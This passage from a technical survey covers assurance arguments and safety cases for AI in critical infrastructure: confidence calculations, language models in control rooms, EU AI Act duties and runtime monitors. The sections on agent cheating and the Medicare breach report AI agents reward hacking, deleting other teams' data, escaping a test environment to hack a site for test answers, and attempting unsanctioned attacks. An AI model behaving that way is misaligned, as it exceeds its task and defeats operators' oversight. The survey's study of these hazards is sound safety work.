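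In a 2026 paper, Herd and colleagues propose a "compositional semantics" for assurance arguments, which aims to provide one consistent set of calculation rules for a whole GSN diagram. They use Subjective Logic, a relative of Dempster-Shafer theory that also divides opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. They assign an opinion to each claim and each link in the diagram, because even perfect evidence may not fully establish the claim above it. In their small example, perfect evidence and a belief of 0.95 in each link give a belief of 0.86 in the top claim.

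They do not try their rules on Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples, but the case of the 21 hazards is easy to work out. When several claims must all be true, Herd and colleagues multiply instead of averaging. With the usual setting, which counts half of the uncertainty in a claim's favour, each sound proof contributes a probability of 0.85. Leaving out any doubt about the links, the results are:

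| Case | Probability of the top claim |
|---|---|
| 21 hazards, all the proofs sound | 3% |
| 21 hazards, one proof worthless | 0.3% |
| The first 19 hazards counted as one, all the proofs sound | 62% |

Under the new rules, a worthless proof cuts the result to less than a tenth, so the other evidence no longer hides it. But the sound argument gets only 3%, which no regulator would accept, and the result depends far more on how the analysts count hazards than it did with averaging. The rules therefore answer one of Graydon and Holloway's objections but strengthen another.

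Multiplying also assumes the premises rest on separate evidence. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that this is often untrue, for instance when several performance measures come from the same dataset or AI model. If all 20 proofs came from the same theorem prover, their errors might well coincide, and 3% would be too low.

### Language models as the experts

All these methods need someone to supply the starting figures. One way to collect them is a Delphi exercise, in which experts make estimates separately, read each other's reasons and then revise their own figures. Barrett and colleagues propose having language models play all the experts. A company could then repeat the exercise at little cost, and a regulator could read all the reasoning behind an estimate.

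They worked on an argument that a general-purpose AI model is not capable enough to give attackers much help (the next section covers arguments of this type). It includes the claim that the developer can detect a new kind of cyberattack and take the model offline within a week. To do this, the developer must detect the attack within a day, revise the safety case within five more days and remove the model within another day. The estimates for these three steps were 48%, 81% and 56%. Multiplying them gives 22% confidence in the claim. Adding up the doubts instead gives 115%, so that method guarantees no confidence in the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby later confirmed that multiplying is the right method here, because each step depends on the one before.

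Barrett and colleagues also calculated that 95% confidence in a fragment of the argument with only seven components requires about 99.3% confidence in each component. They doubt that anyone could justify such high figures, especially for claims about the future, and expect a complete argument to be harder still.

In their view, using language models makes the estimates reproducible and potentially more transparent, but neither property makes the estimates correct. As Graydon and Holloway point out, a method that always answers "medium" is perfectly repeatable. A regulator would also need evidence of calibration, such as a record showing that about 80% of the claims the models rated at 80% turned out to be true.

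Under the rule for failure-free tests, about 430 claims rated 99.3% would all have to turn out to be true to show with 95% confidence that no more than 0.7% of such claims are false. Collecting that record would be slow, because accidents are rare and companies usually keep their safety arguments confidential. The claims would also have to be independent. If the models misjudge one type of evidence, they may make the same mistake in every safety case that relies on it, and using more models won't help much if they were all trained on the same texts.

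## General-purpose language models in control rooms

A language model takes text, and often images, as input and produces text. The same general-purpose model can explain an alarm, summarise a maintenance manual or draft an email. If engineers connect it to software tools, it becomes an agent that can take actions such as searching a database or changing a setting. Engineers could define failure for the neural networks in the earlier cases because each performed one task. A general-purpose model has no such definition of failure, and its test scores are hard to turn into a claim about a plant's safety.

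### Office work, advice and control

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) sets out where AI fits in a plant. CISA wrote it with the Australian Signals Directorate and seven other agencies from the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. The guidance sorts AI uses by their place in the plant's network:

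| Level | What is there | Uses of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | They supply data for training models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small predictive models detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a safe state |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | Predictive models warn operators of equipment faults |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | Models predict maintenance needs and give operators recommendations |
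| 4–5 | Business networks | Language models and agents improve workflows, and other AI analyses plant and office data |

Language models typically run at levels 4 and 5, sometimes using data exported from the plant. The AI that acts on equipment directly is usually a small predictive model in a local controller. The guidance names no plants, so it doesn't show how common these uses are.

A language model's mistake can reach level 1 even if the office and control networks are not connected, for example when an engineer asks an AI office assistant for a pressure setting and types the answer into a controller. The separation between the networks may also weaken, because vendors are building AI into their equipment and the agencies expect devices with AI that can modify control.

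### What the cyber agencies advise

The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments, because AI may be too unreliable to make critical decisions alone and can produce plausible but false information. They also want operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, since problems can escalate before anyone notices. Every process that uses AI should be able to fall back to conventional automation or manual control.

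Safety decisions can look like routine administration. If a language model schedules maintenance at the pump station and postpones the annual test of the pressure trip, a broken trip can go unnoticed for longer, which raises the trip's probability of failure on demand.

CISA's guidance is voluntary and sets no maximum error rate. In its fictional example, a tool that predicts generator failures has to reduce downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, but its false alarms only have to be "rare". If a generator fails once in ten years and the tool raises one false alarm a month, 120 of 121 alarms are false even if the tool catches the real failure, and staff would have good reason to stop responding. The guidance does tell operators to compare false alarms with the frequency of real faults, which would expose this problem.

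### Why the earlier methods do not carry over

The proofs about ACAS Xu covered networks with five numerical inputs, and the proofs about power grids covered each load between 60% and 100% of its maximum. Nobody can define the range of sensible inputs to a language model so precisely. A prompt of 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 has 10⁴⁰⁰ possible versions, most of them nonsense. A verifier would also need an exact specification, such as "never overload this line." "Give good advice about this alarm" is not exact, because good advice depends on the state of the plant and on what the operator already knows.

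Statistical testing doesn't require that kind of specification, but it does require an operational profile and someone who can recognise a bad answer. The profile changes as staff learn what the tool does well. They may start by asking about manuals and, a year later, ask which valve to close. A test based on the first year's questions is then weak evidence of how the tool will perform in the second.

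Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, add that suppliers may update a model without notice, so the system's owner can't freeze the version that passed the tests. Even a change of settings can matter. With some models, the supplier can set how much reasoning the model does before it answers, and might reduce it to save money.

### Test scores beside integrity levels

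Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured how consistently models answer questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The Google researchers wrote 136 sets of four similar questions and put each question to 18 models six times. From the results, they calculated the chance that a model would answer all four questions correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row:

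| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The top five models averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure, compared with 96–98% on a single try. Reducing the reasoning effort lowered the scores of GPT-6.2 Astra and two other models by 18 to 20 percentage points on the stricter measure.

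These scores are not directly comparable with the safety integrity levels, because they measure performance on exam questions, which are not a sample of the questions operators ask in a control room. GPT-6.2 Astra's error rate of 2.2% would otherwise fall in the band for SIL 1, which allows a failure on up to one demand in ten. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model had failed it during development, which makes the exam harder than a random set of easy questions. Operators' questions could still be harder, since many of them require knowledge of the particular plant. About 73% of the wrong answers were errors in reading images, so a tool that reads trend charts may do much worse than one that works only with text.

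The safety case also needs the frequency of dangerous wrong answers, which the exam does not measure. At 100 questions a day, an error rate of 2.2% gives about 800 wrong answers a year. Most might concern spare parts, but one might tell an operator to ignore a real surge.

The results are more useful for showing that one popular safeguard, asking the model the same question again, does almost nothing to reduce errors. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were independent, four tries at the same question would all be wrong about twice in ten million. The measured rate is 2.1%, almost the same as for a single try, because the model gets a few questions wrong nearly every time, which is a common-cause failure.

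A human check looks more promising than a check by a second model. On a larger set of candidate questions, people did best on images and worst on mathematics and step-by-step procedures, while models showed the reverse pattern. An operator who looks at the instruments may therefore catch mistakes that a second model would repeat. That benefit disappears if the operator only reads the model's answer and finds it convincing.

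### How often agents cheat

Agents can also complete a task in ways the user would not accept. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a much higher rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using.

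The 0.8% is an average over 25 scenarios, so it does not establish SIL 2, even though a failure probability of 0.8% would fall in that band. A model that cheated in one run out of five in one scenario and never in the other 24 would have the same average. If a plant's work resembles that one scenario, the relevant rate is 20%.

The rate also depends on what the agent has seen. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When the agents knew that passing the visible tests was enough, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among agents who saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated. So if several agents at a utility share a work log, one bad entry could change how the others behave,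 and a rate measured on a single agent with an empty log would no longer apply.

Cheating by AI agents is also hard to measure. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, uses a language model to check records of agents' work for cheating, and treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. NIST, the American standards agency, likewise says its counts reflect what its current tool detected and are not absolute claims about any model. A safety case needs an upper limit on how often cheating occurs, which a detector cannot provide if it misses an unknown share of cases.

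### The breach of a Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not find out until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

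An accuracy test would not reveal this hazard because it checks only the agent's final answer, not how the agent got it. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in July a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. If they had found and submitted the answers, they would have received full marks for accuracy.

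The same problem could occur less visibly in a plant. Suppose a manager asks an agent to reduce the number of active alarms, and the agent does so by raising the alarm limits. It has completed the task, but operators no longer get a warning when the pressure reaches 9 bar.

Higher accuracy does not necessarily make such behaviour rarer. GPT-6 Astra got 96.8% of the questions in Humanity's First Exam right on a single try, but in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), it attempted attacks outside its task more often than two earlier OpenAI models. AISI had asked it only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation. All the actions were simulated, and AISI had switched off the filters OpenAI uses to block such activity, so the result describes what the model attempts, not how often the finished product would succeed.

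The Medicare case also matters to operators who use no AI. A conventional hazard study covers the plant's own equipment and software, and perhaps human attackers. It now also has to cover an AI agent that belongs to someone else and has no hostile instructions. The cyber agencies tell operators to make vendors disclose signs that their AI can act inappropriately, but a disclosure clause doesn't protect an organisation that has no contract with the developer.

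### What developers' safety cases cover

AI developers have also started to use safety cases, mostly to decide whether to release a model. In a common type, the inability argument, the developer argues that the model is not capable enough to give much help with, for example, a cyberattack. A plant operator needs almost the opposite claim, that the model can do a particular job reliably, so even a sound inability argument gives the operator no reason to trust the model's advice about a valve.

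Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that these cases focus on the moment of release. They argue that an aerospace engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that tests are only part of the evidence. Many of the AI cases instead conclude that a model is safe because testers found no problem in the finished product. Feakins and colleagues want developers to identify hazards before training and to keep the case up to date until they retire the model.

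Clymer and colleagues, whose framework many later AI safety cases build on, focused on release decisions but said that developers could adapt the framework to decisions about training. Developers' documents also cover more than final tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has sections on training data, internal use, safeguards and threat modelling. Its tracked risk categories are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

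The operator has good reason to write the plant's safety case, since developers can't list the hazards of a plant they have never heard of. But the operator receives a finished model and can't inspect the development decisions behind it, so if the developer has no record of them, nobody can supply that part of the evidence.

### Two structures for the operator's case

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the University of York, divides the work between developer and operator and arranges the safety case in layers. The top layer is an ethical argument about who benefits and who bears the risk. Below it, a system argument covers the plant's hazards and the safeguards against them. The last layer is an argument about the AI model, with one version for general-purpose models and another for models with a specific purpose. A utility that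 connects a general-purpose model to its own manuals can justify that addition in the purpose-specific version.

The main advantage is that requirements come from the hazards. In one of the paper's examples, a neural network on a satellite detects wildfires. The system must find 95% of the active fires it images, locate each within 200 metres and raise no more false alerts than the existing service, which averages 52 a month. These limits reflect what the emergency services need. A control room could set similar limits for a language model's advice about alarms before choosing a model.

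Habli and colleagues also point out that a runtime monitor can let the safety case rest on weaker claims about the model. They acknowledge that monitoring is difficult when there is no correct answer to compare with during operation, as with image classifiers. Written advice usually has no such answer either. Their structure has a place for evidence about a general-purpose model, but it does not include a method for turning test scores into a failure probability.

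Lee and colleagues, at Australia's national science agency, offer templates for different types of claim, argument and evidence. One is for systems whose tasks have no reliable correct answer, and developers use it to argue that the AI is no worse than whatever it replaces. Another handles updates by linking claims to measurements that continue after release. Their case study is a government tool for evaluating tenders, where a mistake wastes money but causes no physical damage.

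Comparing operators' decisions with and without a language model is attractive for a control room because it needs no perfect standard, but it can take a lot of testing. Suppose operators choose a dangerous response to 2% of simulated alarms without the model and 1% with it. To have an 80% chance of showing this improvement at the usual 5% significance level, the company needs about 1,800 simulated alarms with the model and another 1,800 without it. It would have to repeat the tests with the model after every major update. Operators' performance without the model may also be a poor standard, since nobody may ever have assessed it.

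### From a test score to a risk

Neither structure calculates how often people would come to harm. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that a risk model should do this and feed its results into the safety case. A risk model lays out each path from a hazard to a harm and estimates how likely and how severe that harm is. A capability score is one input to that estimate.

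An invented example for the pump station shows the difference. Suppose four serious alarms occur a year, and the operator asks a language model what to do each time. The model gives dangerous advice 2% of the time, the operator follows half of that advice, and a conventional interlock fails to block the resulting command one time in 100. The frequency of accidents is

$$4 \times 0.02 \times 0.5 \times 0.01 = 0.0004 \text{ a year},$$

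or one in 2,500 years. But an interlock can block only a command. If the dangerous advice is to ignore the alarm, there is no command to block, and the same calculation without the interlock gives one accident in 25 years. The company would learn more from finding out which kind of advice is more common than from reducing the model's error rate from 2% to 1%.

The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, which is doubtful. An unusual alarm that misleads the model may also confuse the operator, who would then follow bad advice more than half the time. Touzet and colleagues say that published estimates of AI risk often overlook such dependencies. A risk model still relies on guesses, but a reviewer can see and change each one.

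Touzet and colleagues also looked at five industries, including nuclear power and aviation, and found that all five combine probabilities with fixed rules for the worst events. They think AI needs both, but they consider today's models too opaque to support strong guarantees. An operator can still get a fixed guarantee from the equipment around the model.

### What an operator can argue without access to the model

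Without the model's weights or training records, the operator's best argument is one that hardly depends on the model. In the pump example, the operator can recalculate the accident rate with much more pessimistic assumptions about the advice:

| Share of advice that is dangerous | The interlock can block the result | It cannot |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | One accident in 2,500 years | One in 25 years |
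| 30% | One in 167 years | One in 20 months |
| 100% | One in 50 years | One in 6 months |

The last row is an extreme case, since staff would soon stop following advice that was always wrong. If the company can tolerate one accident in 50 years, it needs no evidence about the model for the first kind of advice. If it can tolerate only one in 1,000 years, it can add a better interlock or try to show that the model is wrong less often.

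For the second kind of advice, the company could instead require staff to carry out the standard response to every serious alarm, whatever the model recommends, and let them consult the model only afterwards. The safety case would then need evidence, for example from unannounced drills, that staff follow this rule under pressure.

Operators can also check for themselves what the model is connected to. The cyber agencies recommend pushing data out of the plant's network instead of giving the AI lasting access to it. An inspector can confirm from the equipment that data flows only one way, and it will still flow only one way after the supplier changes the model. This restriction limits what an AI agent can do, but people can still act on the agent's advice.

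Tests can support a modest claim about one version of a model. If it gives no dangerous advice in 300 realistic simulated alarms, the rule for failure-free tests puts the upper limit on its rate of dangerous advice at 1%, with 95% confidence. This limit applies only to that version with the same settings and instructions, so the contract should let the operator keep the version until its replacement passes the same tests. CISA suggests asking whether the product can run on site without continuous access to the vendor's cloud, because running it that way would make an unannounced change less likely. The operator also has to keep records of the model's inputs and recommendations.

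An agent that can change control settings is much harder to justify. Three hundred clean simulations provide little evidence about behaviour that appears only after the agent has seen another agent cheat or met an unfamiliar obstacle to its task. Unless a conventional system checks every command against fixed limits, the operator would have to rely on the developer's assurance that the agent stays within its task, without being able to verify that assurance.

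## What the EU AI Act requires of AI in critical infrastructure

An operator who cannot inspect a model depends on its supplier for evidence. From 2 December 2027, the EU's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), will require some suppliers to produce that evidence. The Act sets no maximum failure probability and does not require an assurance case by name. For most infrastructure AI, the provider (the company that develops the system and supplies it under its own name) checks its own compliance.

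### Which systems count as high-risk

The Act's strictest rules for permitted AI apply to systems it classes as high-risk. In infrastructure, these are safety components used to run critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) add a condition, which the law firm McCann FitzGerald calls "a narrow gateway" in *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, that the operator must be an organisation a member state has identified as critical under the 2022 resilience directive.

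The same pressure monitor could therefore be high-risk at one water company but not at its neighbour. The provider may not know whether its customer is classed as critical, because operators do not have to reveal this. The Commission says that providers can choose to meet the high-risk rules anyway, and that a critical operator can require this in the contract without explaining why.

The infrastructure category excludes several safety-critical uses of AI. The nuclear parts of power stations have their own treaties and laws. Aircraft, trains and cars come under product laws that are due to adopt matching AI requirements. So the category would not cover a reactor trip system, ACAS Xu, a train's obstacle detector or a driverless taxi.

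### A pressure monitor and a demand forecast

A component is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI that monitors water pressure fits the first part of this definition because it is meant to detect conditions that could burst a main. The draft guidelines therefore class it as high-risk.

The Commission excludes AI that forecasts electricity demand to make the grid more efficient because, it says, other systems handle the core safety functions. A bad forecast can still leave a grid unable to survive the loss of its largest generator, but the Commission treats such effects as too indirect to count. It even excludes forecasts of grid imbalances, though it acknowledges that a faulty one "can affect grid stability".

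These are some of the Commission's other examples:

| Area | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Detecting anomalies to support decisions on critical functions such as grid stability or shutdown | Detecting anomalies for a human operator to check; warning of a likely outage |
| Road traffic | Adjusting traffic lights; live translation between drivers and the control centre | Analysing traffic flow without changing any signals |
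| Digital infrastructure | Controlling fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | Predicting the load on a network |
| Gas | None given | Predicting when pipelines need maintenance |

The two kinds of anomaly detection are hard to tell apart because in both, the AI finds something odd in the grid's data and a person decides what to do. Under the guidelines, human involvement does not change a system's classification, which makes the distinction harder to justify. Since classification depends on the purpose the provider declares, a provider might be able to avoid the high-risk rules by describing the same product differently.

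The Commission also wants assessors to consider whether another system could prevent the harm if the AI failed, but its draft does not specify how reliable that backup must be. A relief valve that fails one time in ten might therefore count for as much as one that fails one time in 1,000.

The most difficult case is AI that runs the equipment, such as the neural network that runs the pump to save electricity but often pushes the pressure past 10 bar. The Commission's draft guidelines exclude optimisation tools that have no protective function of their own, but they were published before *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, amended the Act. Under the amended text, an optimisation tool still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, likewise describes two routes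 into the category, one based on purpose and one on the consequences of failure.

By the second route, the pump controller looks high-risk, and a neural network that sets the output of power stations might too. A recital in the original Act supports the opposite reading, because it describes infrastructure safety components as components the infrastructure can function without. The Commission planned to adopt final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*. These guidelines will not be binding. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledges that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

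### What the provider has to do

Suppose a provider sells a neural network that recognises pressure surges and cuts a pump's power, and the buyer is a critical water company. The Act's main duties would apply as follows:

1. The provider manages risk throughout the system's life. It identifies foreseeable hazards, including those from misuse, reduces them, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It also tests the network against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has set in advance.
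2. The training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. Recordings made only in summer would be a weakness if the pipes also have to work in frost.
3. Technical documentation describes the design, the training and the tests, and includes signed and dated test reports.
4. The system logs events automatically. The provider and the operator each keep the logs they control for at least six months. If the valve that causes surges fails once every two years, there is a 78% chance that six months of logs contain no surge at all, so the water company should keep them much longer.
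5. Staff must be able to understand the system's limits, override it and stop it. Nobody can override a trip that acts within 200 milliseconds, so oversight here mostly means testing it and being able to take it out of service.
6. The system must be accurate, robust and secure to an "appropriate" level, and the instructions must declare its accuracy.
7. After the sale, the provider collects data on how the system performs and reports serious incidents. If an incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, the deadline is two days.

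A declared accuracy can be almost meaningless. Suppose the network classifies every second as normal or dangerous, and a ten-second surge occurs once every two years. A network that never cuts the power would miss every surge and still be right more than 99.9999% of the time. The water company therefore needs to know what share of surges the network misses.

Incident reports will not show that share either. If the network misses a surge and the main happens to hold, nobody is hurt and nothing is disrupted, so the miss is not a serious incident. The provider's own monitoring should record the miss, but only if someone notices it. The Omnibus dropped plans for a compulsory monitoring template, and the Commission will instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

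The Omnibus helps companies that build on someone else's model more. A supplier whose model becomes part of a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on what information and technical access it will give. An operator that turns an ordinary AI product into a safety component becomes the provider, and the original provider must then share documentation and known failure modes. The original provider can avoid that duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system, and developers of general-purpose AI products have an obvious reason to do so.

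### No failure limit, and usually no outside assessor

The words "acceptable" and "appropriate" leave the choice of numbers to the provider. Suppose one provider lets its surge detector miss 5% of surges and another allows only 0.2%. To show this at 95% confidence, the first needs 59 failure-free tests and the second about 1,500. With one valve fault every two years, the first limit allows a burst main every 40 years and the second every 1,000 years. Both providers could document every step the Act requires. An authority could challenge the first provider's judgement, but it would have no legal limit to compare the 5% with.

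The documentation has to demonstrate that the system meets the Act's requirements, which is close to what an assurance case does. But the Act does not require a structured argument linking the test results to the safety of the pump station, or a record of the doubts that could undermine that argument. A provider could voluntarily write a safety case and use it to organise the documents, but would still need the water company's help, because the provider may know nothing about the station's valves and backups.

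Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, providers of AI for critical infrastructure assess their own conformity, without a notified body (an independent organisation authorised to assess products). The Act's annex *Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* requires the provider to verify its quality management system, examine its technical documentation, and confirm that it developed the system as documented.

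British nuclear regulators, by contrast, expect people outside the supplier's organisation to examine the finished software. National authorities under the AI Act can demand a provider's documents, investigate and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. But they will usually do this after the system is on sale, and perhaps after it has failed.

### The delay to December 2027

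These duties were set to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for infrastructure and the Act's other listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It attributes the delay to late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities.

Systems on the market before the new date are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers every unit of a model, including those sold later. If a provider sells one surge detector in November 2027, it can still sell identical ones in 2035 without meeting the new requirements. AI intended for public authorities, which might include AI for some publicly run waterworks, has to comply by 2 August 2030 even if its design hasn't changed.

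This gives providers a reason to leave old designs alone, even when a redesign would make them safer. It is also unclear whether retraining counts as a significant change. The original Act treats a significant change as one that the first conformity assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or the system's purpose. An exempt system never had a conformity assessment, so there is none to compare the retrained version with.

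### Whether the standards contain numbers

A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act that the standard covers. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these standards in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). By October 2026, they had published one, on quality management, and the rest were still in development. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a published standard gives a presumption of compliance only after the Commission has reviewed it and cited it in the EU's Official Journal.

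To save time, the standards bodies decided in October 2025 to skip the final vote on a draft if the consultation on it went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) states that comments from the consultation then go into the next version. According to the law firm CMS, several members of the technical committee warned that the faster process could undermine consensus. The timetable is still tight, as CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, the draft on logging, transparency and human oversight, is due to be published on 30 May 2027, six months before the duties begin.

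A numerical limit would fit most naturally in the risk management standard, but the May draft of CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) "does not specify acceptable risk levels". It requires providers to set their own objective criteria, taking into account what is technically achievable and generally accepted as good practice. For example, a provider would find it harder to defend a 5% limit on missed surges if most surge detectors came to miss fewer than 1%.

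The ISO/IEC technical report on functional safety and AI, published in 2024, deals more directly with engineering. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing functional safety standards are sufficient for class I. They leave gaps for class II, but engineers can identify additional methods to fill them. Engineers cannot yet identify such methods for class III.

This classification helps engineers decide what evidence they need, but it adds no failure limits for AI. The numerical limits still come from the safety integrity levels in IEC 61508. Neither the report nor its planned successor is a harmonised standard, so following them gives a provider no presumption of compliance with the Act.

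### Procedures or numerical limits

The best argument for procedural rules is that one law has to cover very different products. The AI Act applies to software that screens job applicants as well as software that monitors water supplies, and no single failure probability would make sense for both. Even within infrastructure, some systems have no defensible failure probability. A tool that looks for any unusual pattern in a grid's data has no list of the patterns it should find, so nobody can calculate what share it misses. A compulsory figure might encourage false precision, such as counting replayed recordings as new tests. Procedures can also adapt as technology improves, without a change in the law.

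But a provider can follow a procedure thoroughly and still sell a poor product. A 0.2% limit on missed surges would exclude the detector that misses 5% of them. Common limits would also let operators compare products. Providers could still cheat by choosing easy tests, so a limit would have to come with a confidence level and a realistic operational profile.

The EU already sets numerical safety criteria where a law covers one kind of product, such as an indicative death rate for automated vehicles and a limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for catastrophic aircraft failures. Surge detectors could also have a numerical limit, because engineers can define a surge and simulate thousands of examples.

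A compromise is also possible without a new law. The Act already requires providers to declare accuracy metrics, so a harmonised standard could specify which metric to use. For a surge detector, the provider could declare an upper bound, at 95% confidence, on the share of surges it misses, and describe the test conditions. The water company could then calculate how often its main would burst and decide whether to buy the detector.

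The United States has no equivalent federal law. NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework and CISA's guidance are both voluntary, and the NIST framework leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will tolerate. An American provider could choose the same 5% limit as a European one, but neither document would require it to set a threshold before testing or to keep a file that an authority could demand.

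## How design choices decide what can be verified later

The nine cases make different kinds of claim, and few of their numbers are comparable:

| Case | Claim | Unit | Evidence | Main assumption | What would invalidate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sizewell B's computers | They fail to trip the reactor at most once in 1,000 demands | Failures per demand | 5,000 simulated demands, plus analysis of the code | The tests match the mix of real demands | A common kind of fault that the tests left out |
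| ACAS Xu networks | The advice has a stated property throughout a range of encounters | None (true or false) | A solver's proof | The property captures what safety requires | A collision that the property allows |
| Freight train detector | It misses at most one obstacle in 10 million hours | Dangerous failures per hour | A calculation from an assumed error rate | The three modules fail independently | A kind of obstacle that every camera misses |
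| Waymo's cars | They have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers | Crashes per million miles | The record of 271 million miles | Future software and roads resemble past ones | An update that makes the cars worse |
| Power grid networks | No violation exceeds a calculated size | Megawatts or volts | A search over every demand in a range | The grid matches the equations | A failed line, or demand outside the range |
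| Safeguarded AI | Harm is less likely than a stated limit | Probability over a period | A certificate and a small checker | The world model is right | Behaviour that the model rules out |
| Confidence methods | The whole safety argument is correct | Degree of belief | Expert judgements and a formula | The formula reflects how the premises depend on each other | One mistake behind several premises |
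| Language models in control rooms | At most 1% of the advice is dangerous | Share of answers | 300 simulated alarms | Real alarms resemble the simulated ones | An update by the supplier |
| EU AI Act | The product meets the legal requirements | Chosen by the provider | The provider's own tests and documents | The provider chose suitable measures | A measure that hides the dangerous errors |

The evidence in each row depends largely on decisions engineers made before anyone tested the system. Sizewell B's computers return to the same state after every trip, so 5,000 tests could be comparable. Each ACAS Xu network has only five numerical inputs, so a solver can check whole ranges of input values. An operator that uses a language model on a supplier's server may be unable to keep the version it tested.

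### A runtime monitor with a backup controller

Engineers don't have to prove much about a learned controller if a simpler system can take over from it. In this arrangement, called runtime assurance, the learned controller runs the equipment while a runtime monitor checks it. If the equipment is heading for a dangerous state, the monitor switches control to a simple backup controller.

The US Air Force uses the same arrangement with a pilot in place of the learned controller. In May 2016, an F-16 student pilot passed out in a tight turn over Arizona, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) reports that an automatic system then levelled the wings, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations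 for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) points out that the system contains no machine learning, and considers runtime assurance the most likely near-term way to certify advanced controllers until engineers can prove more about neural networks.

The monitor has to act while the backup can still help. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car heading toward a wall two feet away at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but no braking system can stop it in time. They therefore distinguish states that break no safety limit from the smaller set of safe states, from which the backup can keep the system within its limits indefinitely.

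Suppose a neural network sets the pump's speed at the pump station, and the monitor has to keep the pressure below 10 bar, where the old trip cuts the power. The pressure can rise by up to 0.8 bar per second. The monitor takes 0.25 seconds to detect a problem, the switch takes another 0.25 seconds, and the backup needs one second to stop the rise. The pressure can therefore rise by 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 bar before the backup stops it, so the monitor has to trigger at 8.8 bar. If the monitor also measures how fast the pressure is rising, it can trigger later when the rise is slow, for example at 9.85 bar when the rate is 0.1 bar per second.

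### What ASTM F3269 requires of each part

The aviation standard for this arrangement is F3269, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). ASTM, an international standards body, wrote it for unmanned aircraft but says that parts of it may suit manned aircraft and ground systems. It calls the learned controller the "complex function" and the backup the "recovery function". Designers have to show different things about each part:

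| Part | What designers must show |
|---|---|
| Input manager | It rejects or corrects impossible readings and checks that different readings are consistent with each other |
| Safety monitor | It detects that the system is about to leave its safe state, early enough for a recovery, and always selects exactly one source of commands |
| Switch | It obeys only the monitor, and changing the source causes no dangerous jolt |
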